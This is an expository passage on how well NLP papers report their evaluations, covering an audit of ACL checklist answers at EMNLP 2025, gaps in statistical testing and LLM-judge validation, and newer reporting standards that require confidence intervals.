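The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) checklist has 23 questions, including one on whether results come from a single run, an average or a maximum. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined the published answers from EMNLP 2025, a large language-processing conference. In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations for a "No" were empty or at most ten words long. Ten words can be enough, but 281 of the 1,809 checklists also contained contradictions, such as an answer that the study used no datasets or software followed by a description of their documentation. Explanations were best in the section on experiments.

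Audits of the papers themselves find larger gaps. Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Ilia and Aziz examined 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. Of the 61 that used automatic judges of correctness, only 14 checked the judge against human judgments.

The WMT translation competition has the firmest rule on conflicting metrics: its human ranking is official regardless of the automatic scores. The rule works because the organisers pay for one shared evaluation, and ordinary papers have no equivalent.

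Newer proposals focus on statistics. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for software engineering, requires a confidence interval for every main result, along with the exact prompts, the date and the model version. Under Fiedler's checklist, authors should state whether a judge's score is raw or corrected, report the judge's error rates separately for each model, and weaken their claims when those rates are poor or unequal. Arawjo cites proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US standards agency NIST that call for confidence intervals and for mitigating judges' errors. Neither the two conference checklists nor the three audits cover whether the judge that scored a model is related to the source of that model's training labels.
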